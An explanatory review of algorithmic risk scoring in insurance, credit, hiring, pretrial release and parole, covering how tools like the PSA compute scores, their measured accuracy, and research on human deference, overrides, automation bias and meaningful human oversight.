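# Algorithmic scoring in insurance, credit, hiring and parole: human judgement, deference and meaningful oversight

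## How scores enter decisions on insurance, credit, jobs and parole

Algorithmic scoring uses a statistical formula and recorded data to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, make an insurance claim, do well in a job or commit another offence. Insurers, lenders, employers and criminal courts rely on such estimates. Sometimes a computer turns the estimate directly into a price or a refusal. In other cases, a judge, parole board member, recruiter or underwriter sees it first and makes the formal decision. Researchers disagree about how much these decision-makers still use their own judgement, and about how far the people being scored can understand or contest the result.

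A *score* is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a person is to default on a loan, make an insurance claim, reoffend or do well in a job. A *recommendation* is an action proposed on the basis of a score, such as "release" or "interview". It also reflects somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable.

### A score worked out by hand

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the accused person goes home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for this decision. Its developers drew on about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool.

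The PSA covers three outcomes: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. It uses nine facts about the person's age, present charge and past record. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each outcome. The table below shows the points for a new arrest, with an invented defendant in the last column. He is 21, is charged with theft and has one other charge pending. He has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), which led to a jail sentence, and he missed one hearing in the past two years.

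| Fact on record | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 | 2 |
| Total | up to 13 | 9 |

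The total then converts to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the worst score. Nine or more points give a 6, and seven or eight give a 5. At 23, the same man would not get the two points for youth, so he would score a 5.

The scores only estimate risk, and the recommendation comes from a second document, which each jurisdiction writes for itself. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, some of which do not use the scores. A murder charge, for example, leads to "No Release Recommended" whatever the person's record. For most other charges, a 6 for either new arrest or missed hearings leads to the same recommendation if the charge is serious enough for the law to allow detention. If the theft charge meets that condition, the 21-year-old gets "No Release Recommended". The 23-year-old, with a 5 for new arrest and a 4 for missed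 hearings, is recommended for release with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week.

The line between 5 and 6 is a *cut-off*, and other courts set theirs elsewhere. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* assigns both men to release, with closer monitoring for the younger one. Such grids usually do not cover detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that the law determines who is eligible for detention, and that the grid applies only after a judge has decided to release.

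Any cut-off produces *false positives*, people on the risky side of the line who would not have reoffended or missed court, and *false negatives*, people on the safe side who do. According to the Calaveras sheet, 91 percent of people with an arrest score of 1 are likely to stay free of arrest, compared with 55 percent of those with a 5 and 47 percent of those with a 6. (These figures probably come from the PSA's development and validation studies, by way of the guide's templates, and not from the county's own data.) At these rates, if a court detained everyone with a 6, 47 in every 100 of them would have stayed free of arrest. If it also detained everyone with a 5, it would add a group in which most people would have stayed free of arrest. If it released the 5s, 45 in every 100 of them would be arrested again.

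*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in the courts, treats where to draw the line as a normative choice, and no calculation can settle it. Mistaken releases are also more visible than mistaken detentions, because a released person's new arrest is recorded, while a person in jail has no chance to show that they would have returned to court.

### What the person does in each field

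In car and home insurance, people rarely assess individual customers. An insurer's actuaries build a rating formula, a regulator may review it, and software then prices each application. Underwriters, the staff who accept or refuse risks, mostly handle unusual cases. One common input to the formula in the United States is the credit-based insurance score, which uses a credit report to predict future claims rather than repayment. It is standard in most states, although California, Massachusetts and Hawaii bar car insurers from using it. Another input is data from a phone app or in-car device that records driving, including mileage and hard braking. The insurer converts this data into a discount or surcharge.

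Most consumer credit works in much the same way. The lender's system compares the applicant's credit score with the lender's cut-offs and replies, often within seconds. Applications that fall between the cut-offs or fail an identity check go to staff. When an employee decides, the process is still partly automated. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. Some legal rules treat full and partial automation differently, but he argues that many of the risks of discrimination are similar.

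People have more to do in mortgage lending. American lenders commonly submit applications to Desktop Underwriter or Loan Product Advisor, the automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders. If the result is favourable, an underwriter still checks income, documents and the property. If it is unfavourable, the application goes back to the lender, whose underwriter can sometimes approve it manually under separate rules, so human judgement is used mostly on exceptions and referrals.

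In hiring, software screens applications before a recruiter sees them. A filter removes applicants who fail a set condition, and a CV-ranking tool orders the rest by their apparent fit with the job. The recruiter then chooses freely from the applicants on the screen, but in a large pool these may be only the top of the list, so the ranking can rule out an applicant near the bottom before anyone reads the application.

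Someone also has to define a good employee before applicants can be ranked. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether that is the person who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer applicants live further from work and are late more often because of traffic, defining a good employee by punctuality puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better. The recruiter who reads the ranking may never learn which definition the company chose.

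In criminal justice, a person formally decides every case. The PSA goes to a judge, who sets the terms of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* describes the scores as information that judges weigh along with other information. The organization's guide to the grids says this includes the severity of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the person's work, family and housing. Judges need this information because someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Yet the same guide advises courts to limit the types of situation that justify an exception, because otherwise exceptions may overshadow the rule. A judge who follows the guide therefore has discretion but also a reason to use it sparingly.

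At sentencing, a risk tool can inform the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the sentence, and restrictions such as electronic tagging. The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product that some courts and parole authorities also use at other stages. Its inputs include criminal history, substance use, family, employment, education and living situation, but the specifics are proprietary (R Street Institute, 2023).

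Parole boards decide whether a prisoner leaves before the end of the sentence. Wang's *Parole in Perspective* (2025) examines 35 American states where boards have this discretion. A chart by Wang (2025) shows that most state boards must by law consider fixed factors such as the nature of the crime or the result of a risk assessment. The weight given to the score varies a good deal between states. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (2025) reports that California's hearing panels use a risk assessment together with all other relevant information. In Hawaii, a "low" result requires parole unless the board has good cause or specific criteria apply, according to San Quentin News' *Study finds static case factors outweigh person's transformation*. This puts the burden on a board that wants to depart from a favourable score.

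Adoption is easiest to count in the courts, where the choice of tool is public. *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the tool, lists four states that use it throughout (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and nearly 150 counties and cities elsewhere, with some entries as recent as 2026. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, an undated survey of pretrial tools, covers more tools and counts 11 whole states and 178 further counties using the PSA, COMPAS or another common national instrument, and more than 50 counties with a tool of their own. *Parole Board Members Weigh In*, from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports the PSA, reports that most parole boards now rely on risk tools, though these may be only advisory.

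### How accurate the criminal-justice tools are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most of these tools are classical statistical models of the kind researchers have used for decades. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. The only advanced machine-learning tool they could identify in use is at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Simulations give mixed results on whether such methods predict crime any better. One possible reason is that the inputs, such as age and past convictions, are too few and simple for a more complex method to find much more in them.

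The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of quality. If fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a formula that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 puts about one in three pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender in the wrong order.

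Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed tests of 11 common tools on new groups of offenders. They gave most weight to 16 tests that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors, because small studies and developers' own studies tended to report better results. In those 16 tests, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. A tool from the American federal probation system had the highest pooled AUC, 0.73, and no other tool had a pooled AUC above 0.66. Only one of the 16 tests was of the well-known tool COMPAS.

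Pretrial tools do about as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six of them, including the PSA and COMPAS, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. Outside the United States, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues tested a tool called OxRec on 1,770 former prisoners and found a value of 0.71 (*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, 2023).

These figures deserve caution. Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 tests to be at high risk of bias, partly because of how the researchers had analysed the data. The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool can rank people correctly and still overstate everyone's risk, so a judge who reads "40 percent" needs to know the tool's *calibration*, meaning how closely predicted rates match actual ones. Only two of the 36 studies in the review reported this, both for Static-99, a tool for assessing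 sexual offenders. In one, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

Even a well-calibrated tool describes groups of people. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, points out that researchers build these tools from samples of people with similar characteristics, whereas a parole board decides about one individual.

### Following a score, departing from it, and whose agency is at stake

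Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a function of recorded facts, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is the judge's *private information*, meaning relevant facts about a case that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot. ε is noise, such as fatigue or a cue that carries little information. They give remorse as an example of U and demeanour as an example of ε, though a judge may find the two hard to tell apart. The final decision can also rest on aims unrelated to prediction, such as retribution.

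*Deference* means following a tool's score or recommendation because the tool gave it. If a tool recommends release and the judge would have released the defendant anyway, the judge has agreed with the tool without deferring to it, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove deference. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the recommendation.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. Experimenters have found automation bias in many settings. A court's override rate alone cannot establish either tendency, because both depend on whether the algorithm or the judge was right.

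A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must act before an automated output takes effect, even if only by clicking a button. *Meaningful human review* requires a reviewer who has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and who actually considers the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that a process is in effect automated if operators accept its output mainly because a machine produced it. It also explains that staff with the formal power to override a recommendation may still accept it because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on specialised data.

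Such staff lack agency, a term used here in two senses. The *decision-maker's agency* is the capacity of the judge, officer, recruiter or underwriter to form their own judgement and act on it. The *scored person's agency* is the capacity of the person being judged to understand, contest and influence the decision. One can exist without the other. For example, a judge may be free to disregard a COMPAS score whose exact inputs the defendant cannot see. A defendant in New Jersey can recompute a PSA score from the published tables and point out a wrong entry, even if the judge follows every recommendation.

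## When following a score is reasonable and when it costs agency

### The case for deference

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared two ways of predicting how people such as patients, students and prisoners would turn out. In *clinical prediction*, a professional weighs the facts of a case in their head, while in *statistical prediction*, a formula combines the facts the same way every time. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the professional. Danaher criticises rule by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy*, but cites Meehl's work and accepts that people who want better outcomes would often do well to defer to algorithms.

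Formulas have this advantage partly because they are consistent. Two judges can read the same file and decide differently, and the same judge can decide differently after a bad night. Psychologists call this unwanted variation *noise*. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges, lists noise, bias and mistakes among the problems that led institutions to adopt predictive algorithms quickly.

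Noise can do more damage than bias. Suppose that 40 percent of a certain group of defendants will miss court. One judge puts the risk at 20 percent and another at 60. Their average is exactly right, but each of them is 20 points out. A formula that always gives 45 percent is biased upwards, yet it is only 5 points out. Statisticians express this as:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The sum is 0² + 20² = 400 for the two judges and 5² + 0² = 25 for the formula. The court would be more accurate using the formula, even though the formula is wrong every time.

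Consistency also has a drawback, because a formula with a wrong weight repeats the mistake for everyone it affects, while a judge who misreads a file makes only one. Some variation is also useful. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the engineering of safe workplaces, treats the variability of human performance as an asset without which few of the field's usual remedies would work. Two judges who respond differently to the same score may have learned different things about the defendant.

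Meehl's comparison is also limited because it tested formulas against professionals, whereas courts give professionals the formula as advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between how well a tool predicts and whether it improves decisions. A tool that predicts better than judges may still fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they routinely disregard it.

### When an override helps

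Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should abandon the formula. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so the observer should ignore it.

Angelova and colleagues build a model around this kind of private information, which can differ between judges even for the same defendant, since one may notice what another misses. If the formula already makes good use of the recorded facts, which the judge can also see, the judge can improve on it mainly through private information. But what the judge notices in the courtroom mixes *signal*, which helps to predict the outcome, with noise, which does not. An override improves accuracy only if it rests on more signal than noise.

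A judge may override the tool because they want to release more people, even if they accept its ranking of who is risky. To set such cases aside, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who only prefers a different release rate will then have the same rate of missed hearings and new arrests as the algorithm, while one who disagrees about which defendants are risky will have a higher or lower rate, depending on skill.

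Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 150 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 100. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. A reviewer who picked the 100 cases at random would correct about 15 errors and create about 85.

| Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (random choice) | 85 | 220 | 90% |
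| 40 | 60 | 170 | 90% |
| 50 (break-even) | 50 | 150 | 90% |
| 60 | 40 | 130 | 90% |

If the tool makes E errors and the reviewer overrides it in n cases, getting a share r of them right, E + n(1 − 2r) errors remain. The reviewer therefore reduces errors only when r is above one half. A reviewer with 40 right overrides finds errors at well over twice the rate of chance but still adds more errors than they correct. An auditor who knows only that people agree with the tool 90 percent of the time cannot tell which row applies.

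Improving on a tool's recommendations also gets harder as the tool gets more accurate. The reviewer in the last row catches 40 percent of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides just under 5 percent of its correct recommendations, which reduces the total number of errors. With a better tool that makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the same reviewer would remove 20 errors and add about 45, leaving about 75, more than the tool would make alone.

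The break-even of one half assumes all errors are equally bad. If a court thinks a mistaken release is twice as bad as a mistaken detention, overrides towards release must be right more than two times in three to do any good, and overrides towards detention more than one time in three. Nobody can fill in the table directly for a real court, because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated them and concluded that nine in ten judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

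### Legitimacy and the individual case

Danaher argues that government organised around algorithms, which he calls *algocracy*, can lack the right to bind people even when its results are good. In his view, public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. This can happen gradually, as officials adopt a system because it is fast and accurate, and its successors become too complex for anyone to follow.

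Danaher sets a fairly high standard of understanding. Taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors an algorithm uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though they need not grasp every detail. Knowing only that it picks them out is not enough. He sees three obstacles: secrecy laws, machine-learning systems that even their programmers cannot fully explain, and the complex set of other programs with which any new one interacts.

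This objection is weaker against the risk tools that most courts use than against the systems Danaher has in mind, because a court can choose a published tool such as the PSA over a proprietary one such as COMPAS. The argument also concerns public power, so it applies more directly to judges and parole boards than to insurers and lenders.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which the government violates its obligations to the public or the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need another reason to call their rule illegitimate. This objection is strongest when a system governs by itself. A parole board that follows a score is still a public body with obligations to the prisoner, and it can violate them by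 relying on a score that neither the board nor the prisoner understands.

Danaher does not think that a human reviewer solves the problem either. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer cannot assess its output. If only specialists can, everyone else must rely on them, and power passes to an expert elite. He also cites accounts of human-computer chess teams in which the person contributed most by deferring, and top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. Still, Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems, because that would mean losing their benefits. He sees a trade-off between good outcomes and participation, and doubts that any single remedy removes it.

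In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) makes the narrower claim that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A score cannot do this because it generalises from earlier cases. The 21-year-old charged with theft gets a point for his missed hearing whether he forgot the date or was looking after a sick child, and only a person can ask him why he missed it.

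But people generalise too. A judge who thinks that defendants with steady jobs usually come back is also predicting from past cases, but from fewer of them and without a record of how often the prediction was right. If the only question is whether the man will return to court, a human answer may be no more individual than a score, and less reliable. Binns acknowledges that individual justice is in tension with consistency and that people may apply it unevenly, giving one defendant a patient hearing but not the next. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that European law has embraced such a right and American law is moving the same way, but no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

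The case for individual justice is therefore strongest where the decision involves more than prediction. A sentencing judge also has to decide how much blame a person deserves, which can't be inferred from how often similar people reoffend. An insurer setting a price for next year's claims has much less need to judge the customer as an individual.

### Blame and lost practice

A person who reviews scores may also be there to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who had limited control over an automated system but bear the responsibility when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

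One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters, and that the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

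A recruiter who sees only the top of a ranked list is in a similar position if the company is later accused of discrimination. The comparison fits judges less well. A judge can question the lawyers, ignore the score and give reasons, so holding the judge responsible is not obviously unfair. Keeping some responsibility with reviewers also gives them more reason to look at a decision carefully. Elish's argument allows this, as long as the blame matches the control the person actually had.

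Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies give people false confidence in adopting algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm algorithms cause. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public review and approval.

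There were already doubts in the 1980s about whether oversight can work at all. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers could not automate, including the hardest tasks. They must also take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual.

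Operators who monitor an automated process lose the skill of running it by hand. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching does not replace that practice. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In interviews, some professionals who work with scores describe a similar loss.

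Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, an organisation that brings in a computer because human judgement is not good enough gives people what she calls "an impossible task" when it asks them to use that same judgement to tell when the computer is wrong.

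The best reply to Bainbridge's warning is her own conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A parole board does not have to decide in seconds, and a judge who decides every case keeps practising. The warning applies better to a mortgage underwriter, because software settles the routine applications and leaves the difficult ones to the underwriter. It may also apply to a judge with a crowded court list, who has very little time for each person.

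Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. A lender could similarly have underwriters assess some ordinary applications before they see the score. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. She also proposed that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

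### Meaningful human control

These objections raise the question of what a person must be able to do before they, or anyone else, can control an automated decision. The most developed answer comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on has too little information and too few options to be in control. Even someone whose action affects the outcome may lack control if they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or do not understand what the system can do.

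Their account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people can be responsible for actions that have causes outside them. On such a view, handing part of a decision to a machine does not in itself end human responsibility. The authors set two necessary conditions for control:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
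- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

A hiring tool fails the tracking condition if the company wants people who do the job well but the tool ranks applicants by punctuality. Even if the recruiter reads every application, the ranking still does not respond to the company's reasons. Tracing is of little use if it leads only to someone who could not have known what the tool was doing, such as a clerk who confirms results from a formula that nobody has explained.

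Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. A lender's automatic refusal could satisfy both if its managers understand the formula, have good reasons for the factors in it and answer for the results. A decision signed by a judge may still fail both. Some writers on weapons go further and insist that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A court that requires a judge to consider every defendant takes a similar position, and Binns's argument is a reason to take it.

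Control of this kind does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose the reviewer who made 40 right overrides and 60 wrong ones had the authority, information and time to decide, and thought hard about every file. That reviewer exercised judgement but left 170 errors, while a colleague who approved all 1,000 recommendations unread would have left 150. A court that wanted only to minimise errors would choose the colleague. The man who missed his hearing because of a sick child might prefer the reviewer, who would at least listen to him, despite the higher risk of a wrong decision.

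## Experiments on whether people follow algorithmic advice

Court records do not show what detained defendants would have done if released. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases with known outcomes, control the advice, and compare people who see it with people who do not. They can then test whether the advice changes decisions and whether it improves them.

### Too much trust and too little

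Early research came largely from aviation and health care, where people had long worked with automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) distinguished between *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and *errors of commission*, in which a person does what the system suggests although other information shows that it is wrong. A recruiter makes an error of omission by passing over a strong CV that the software failed to highlight, and an error of commission by following the software's recommendation to interview someone who plainly lacks a required licence.

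Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, attribute the automation bias found in this older research to people overestimating automated systems and preferring to avoid the mental work of checking.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Their participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was better than the alternative. Participants who had not seen how it performed were indifferent or preferred to use it. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

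Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what they called *algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 88 percent of participants chose advice from an algorithm over advice from another person. This is compatible with Dietvorst's finding because the participants faced different choices. Logg's participants chose between two advisers, while Dietvorst's could rely on themselves instead of the algorithm, and people generally give advice less weight than their own opinion.

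Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave people a choice between estimates from two equally accurate sources, a statistical model and another person. The 292 participants in Switzerland, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Participants who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust the estimate before submitting it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

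### When other evidence contradicts the score

To test automation bias directly, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands in which a score conflicted with other evidence. Participants acted as members of a school board, a role that ordinary citizens can hold there, and decided which of three new teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a human resources (HR) officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

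The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The last two columns include only participants of Dutch descent. They compare dismissals of a low scorer with a typical Dutch surname and one with the common Moroccan surname El Amrani.

| Survey | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
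| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following advice from the algorithm more than advice from the consultants, and found none in their surveys. Roughly nine in ten participants ignored the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants. Most went by the written evaluation, perhaps because it gave reasons and the score was only a number. This may have been a mistake, because the instructions described the score as 95 percent accurate, and a participant who believed this had good reason to follow it.

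The surnames are a test of *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In March 2020, citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The evidence is thin because the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which counts differences in the expected direction alone. The algorithm did not widen the gap between the surnames, which was 1 point when the score came from the algorithm and nearly 7 points when it came from consultants, though this difference may be due to chance.

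Among civil servants the pattern reversed, and they were less likely to act on a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They were also less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than advice from the consultants. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm with nationality among its risk factors to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over this a few weeks before the survey. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between following the algorithm and following the consultants was small enough to be due to chance. Publicity may therefore have made officials more sceptical, but the survey cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the difference between officials and citizens.

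Experiments with criminal risk scores also show little sign of automatic deference. In these studies, members of the public read about a defendant and predict whether he will reoffend, with or without a score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) did not significantly change their decisions in response to the algorithm, even when the researchers paid them for correct predictions or gave them feedback showing that the algorithm was highly accurate.

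Green and Chen (2019) found that participants followed the score more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists three tests that Green and colleagues proposed for people who decide with the help of an algorithm. They should predict more accurately than they would alone, correctly judge both the algorithm's reliability and their own, and use the algorithm without bias by race or gender. A court could pass the accuracy test and still fail the bias test, even if the score itself treats black and white defendants alike.

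As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out, we can learn little about automation bias from either study. Participants had no other evidence that contradicted the score, and nobody received the same score from a human expert for comparison.

### Monitors and large errors

In the maths experiment, Sele and Chugunova found that participants were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large than when it was small, and their adjustments to the large errors also tended to be smaller. Yet employers and courts often keep a person in the loop to catch the algorithm's worst mistakes. The pattern held for estimates from both the model and other people. Participants also stayed closer to the model's estimates than to other people's, although the two sources gave almost identical numbers. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, but for the model's estimates the loss was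 not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that participants had no information the model lacked. They saw only the nine facts about each student that the model used, such as family background and favourite subject. Both the participant and the model would therefore tend to underestimate a student who did much better than those facts suggested. The result applies best to reviewers who, unlike most judges, have only the information the algorithm uses.

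Being able to adjust the estimate also made participants more confident, with an average score of 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' Oxford Law Blogs summary of the experiment, adds that the balance between uptake and accuracy probably depends on the setting, including the monitor's level of expertise.

Wrong advice can also make people's own judgement worse. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which participants judged several defendants with the support of a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements.

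### Effort and the accuracy of the tool

People may also check less carefully when they know a tool is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this effect and tests it with professional recruiters.

In the model, a job candidate is good (q = 1) with probability p and otherwise bad (q = 0). The machine gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, and the number a measures its precision. When a = 1, the signal is uninformative. As a rises, good candidates get signals closer to 1 and bad candidates get signals closer to 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with signal s is good:

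P(q = 1 | s) = p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can now follow the machine or study the application. A correct decision is worth 1. Studying always reveals the truth but takes effort that subtracts C, which is less than one half, so it is worth 1 − C. Following the machine is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter therefore studies the application only when P lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the machine is likely enough to be right that studying is not worth the effort.

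Suppose that half of the candidates are good and that C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

| Precision (a) | Machine alone is right | Recruiter studies the application | Recruiter with machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

Raising a from 2 to 3 makes the machine better but the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter checks half as many applications. The decisions improve again with a still better machine, a relationship Dell'Acqua calls U-shaped.

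This result depends heavily on the assumption that recruiters who make an effort always find the right answer. Algorithm aversion therefore cannot do harm in the model, because it only makes recruiters check more. Dell'Acqua accepts that effort is less reliable in practice, and expects that the curve would then look more like a J.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the correct decisions were known. Recruiters had either no tool or one of three, and those with a tool knew how accurate it was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the other 32 counted. The table combines the results for the group without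 a tool with the estimated effect of each tool.

| Tool | Tool alone is right | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool clearly spent more time on each application, but it is doubtful whether they also made better decisions. The one-percentage-point difference between them and recruiters with the stronger tool could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, the weaker tool's advantage was of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

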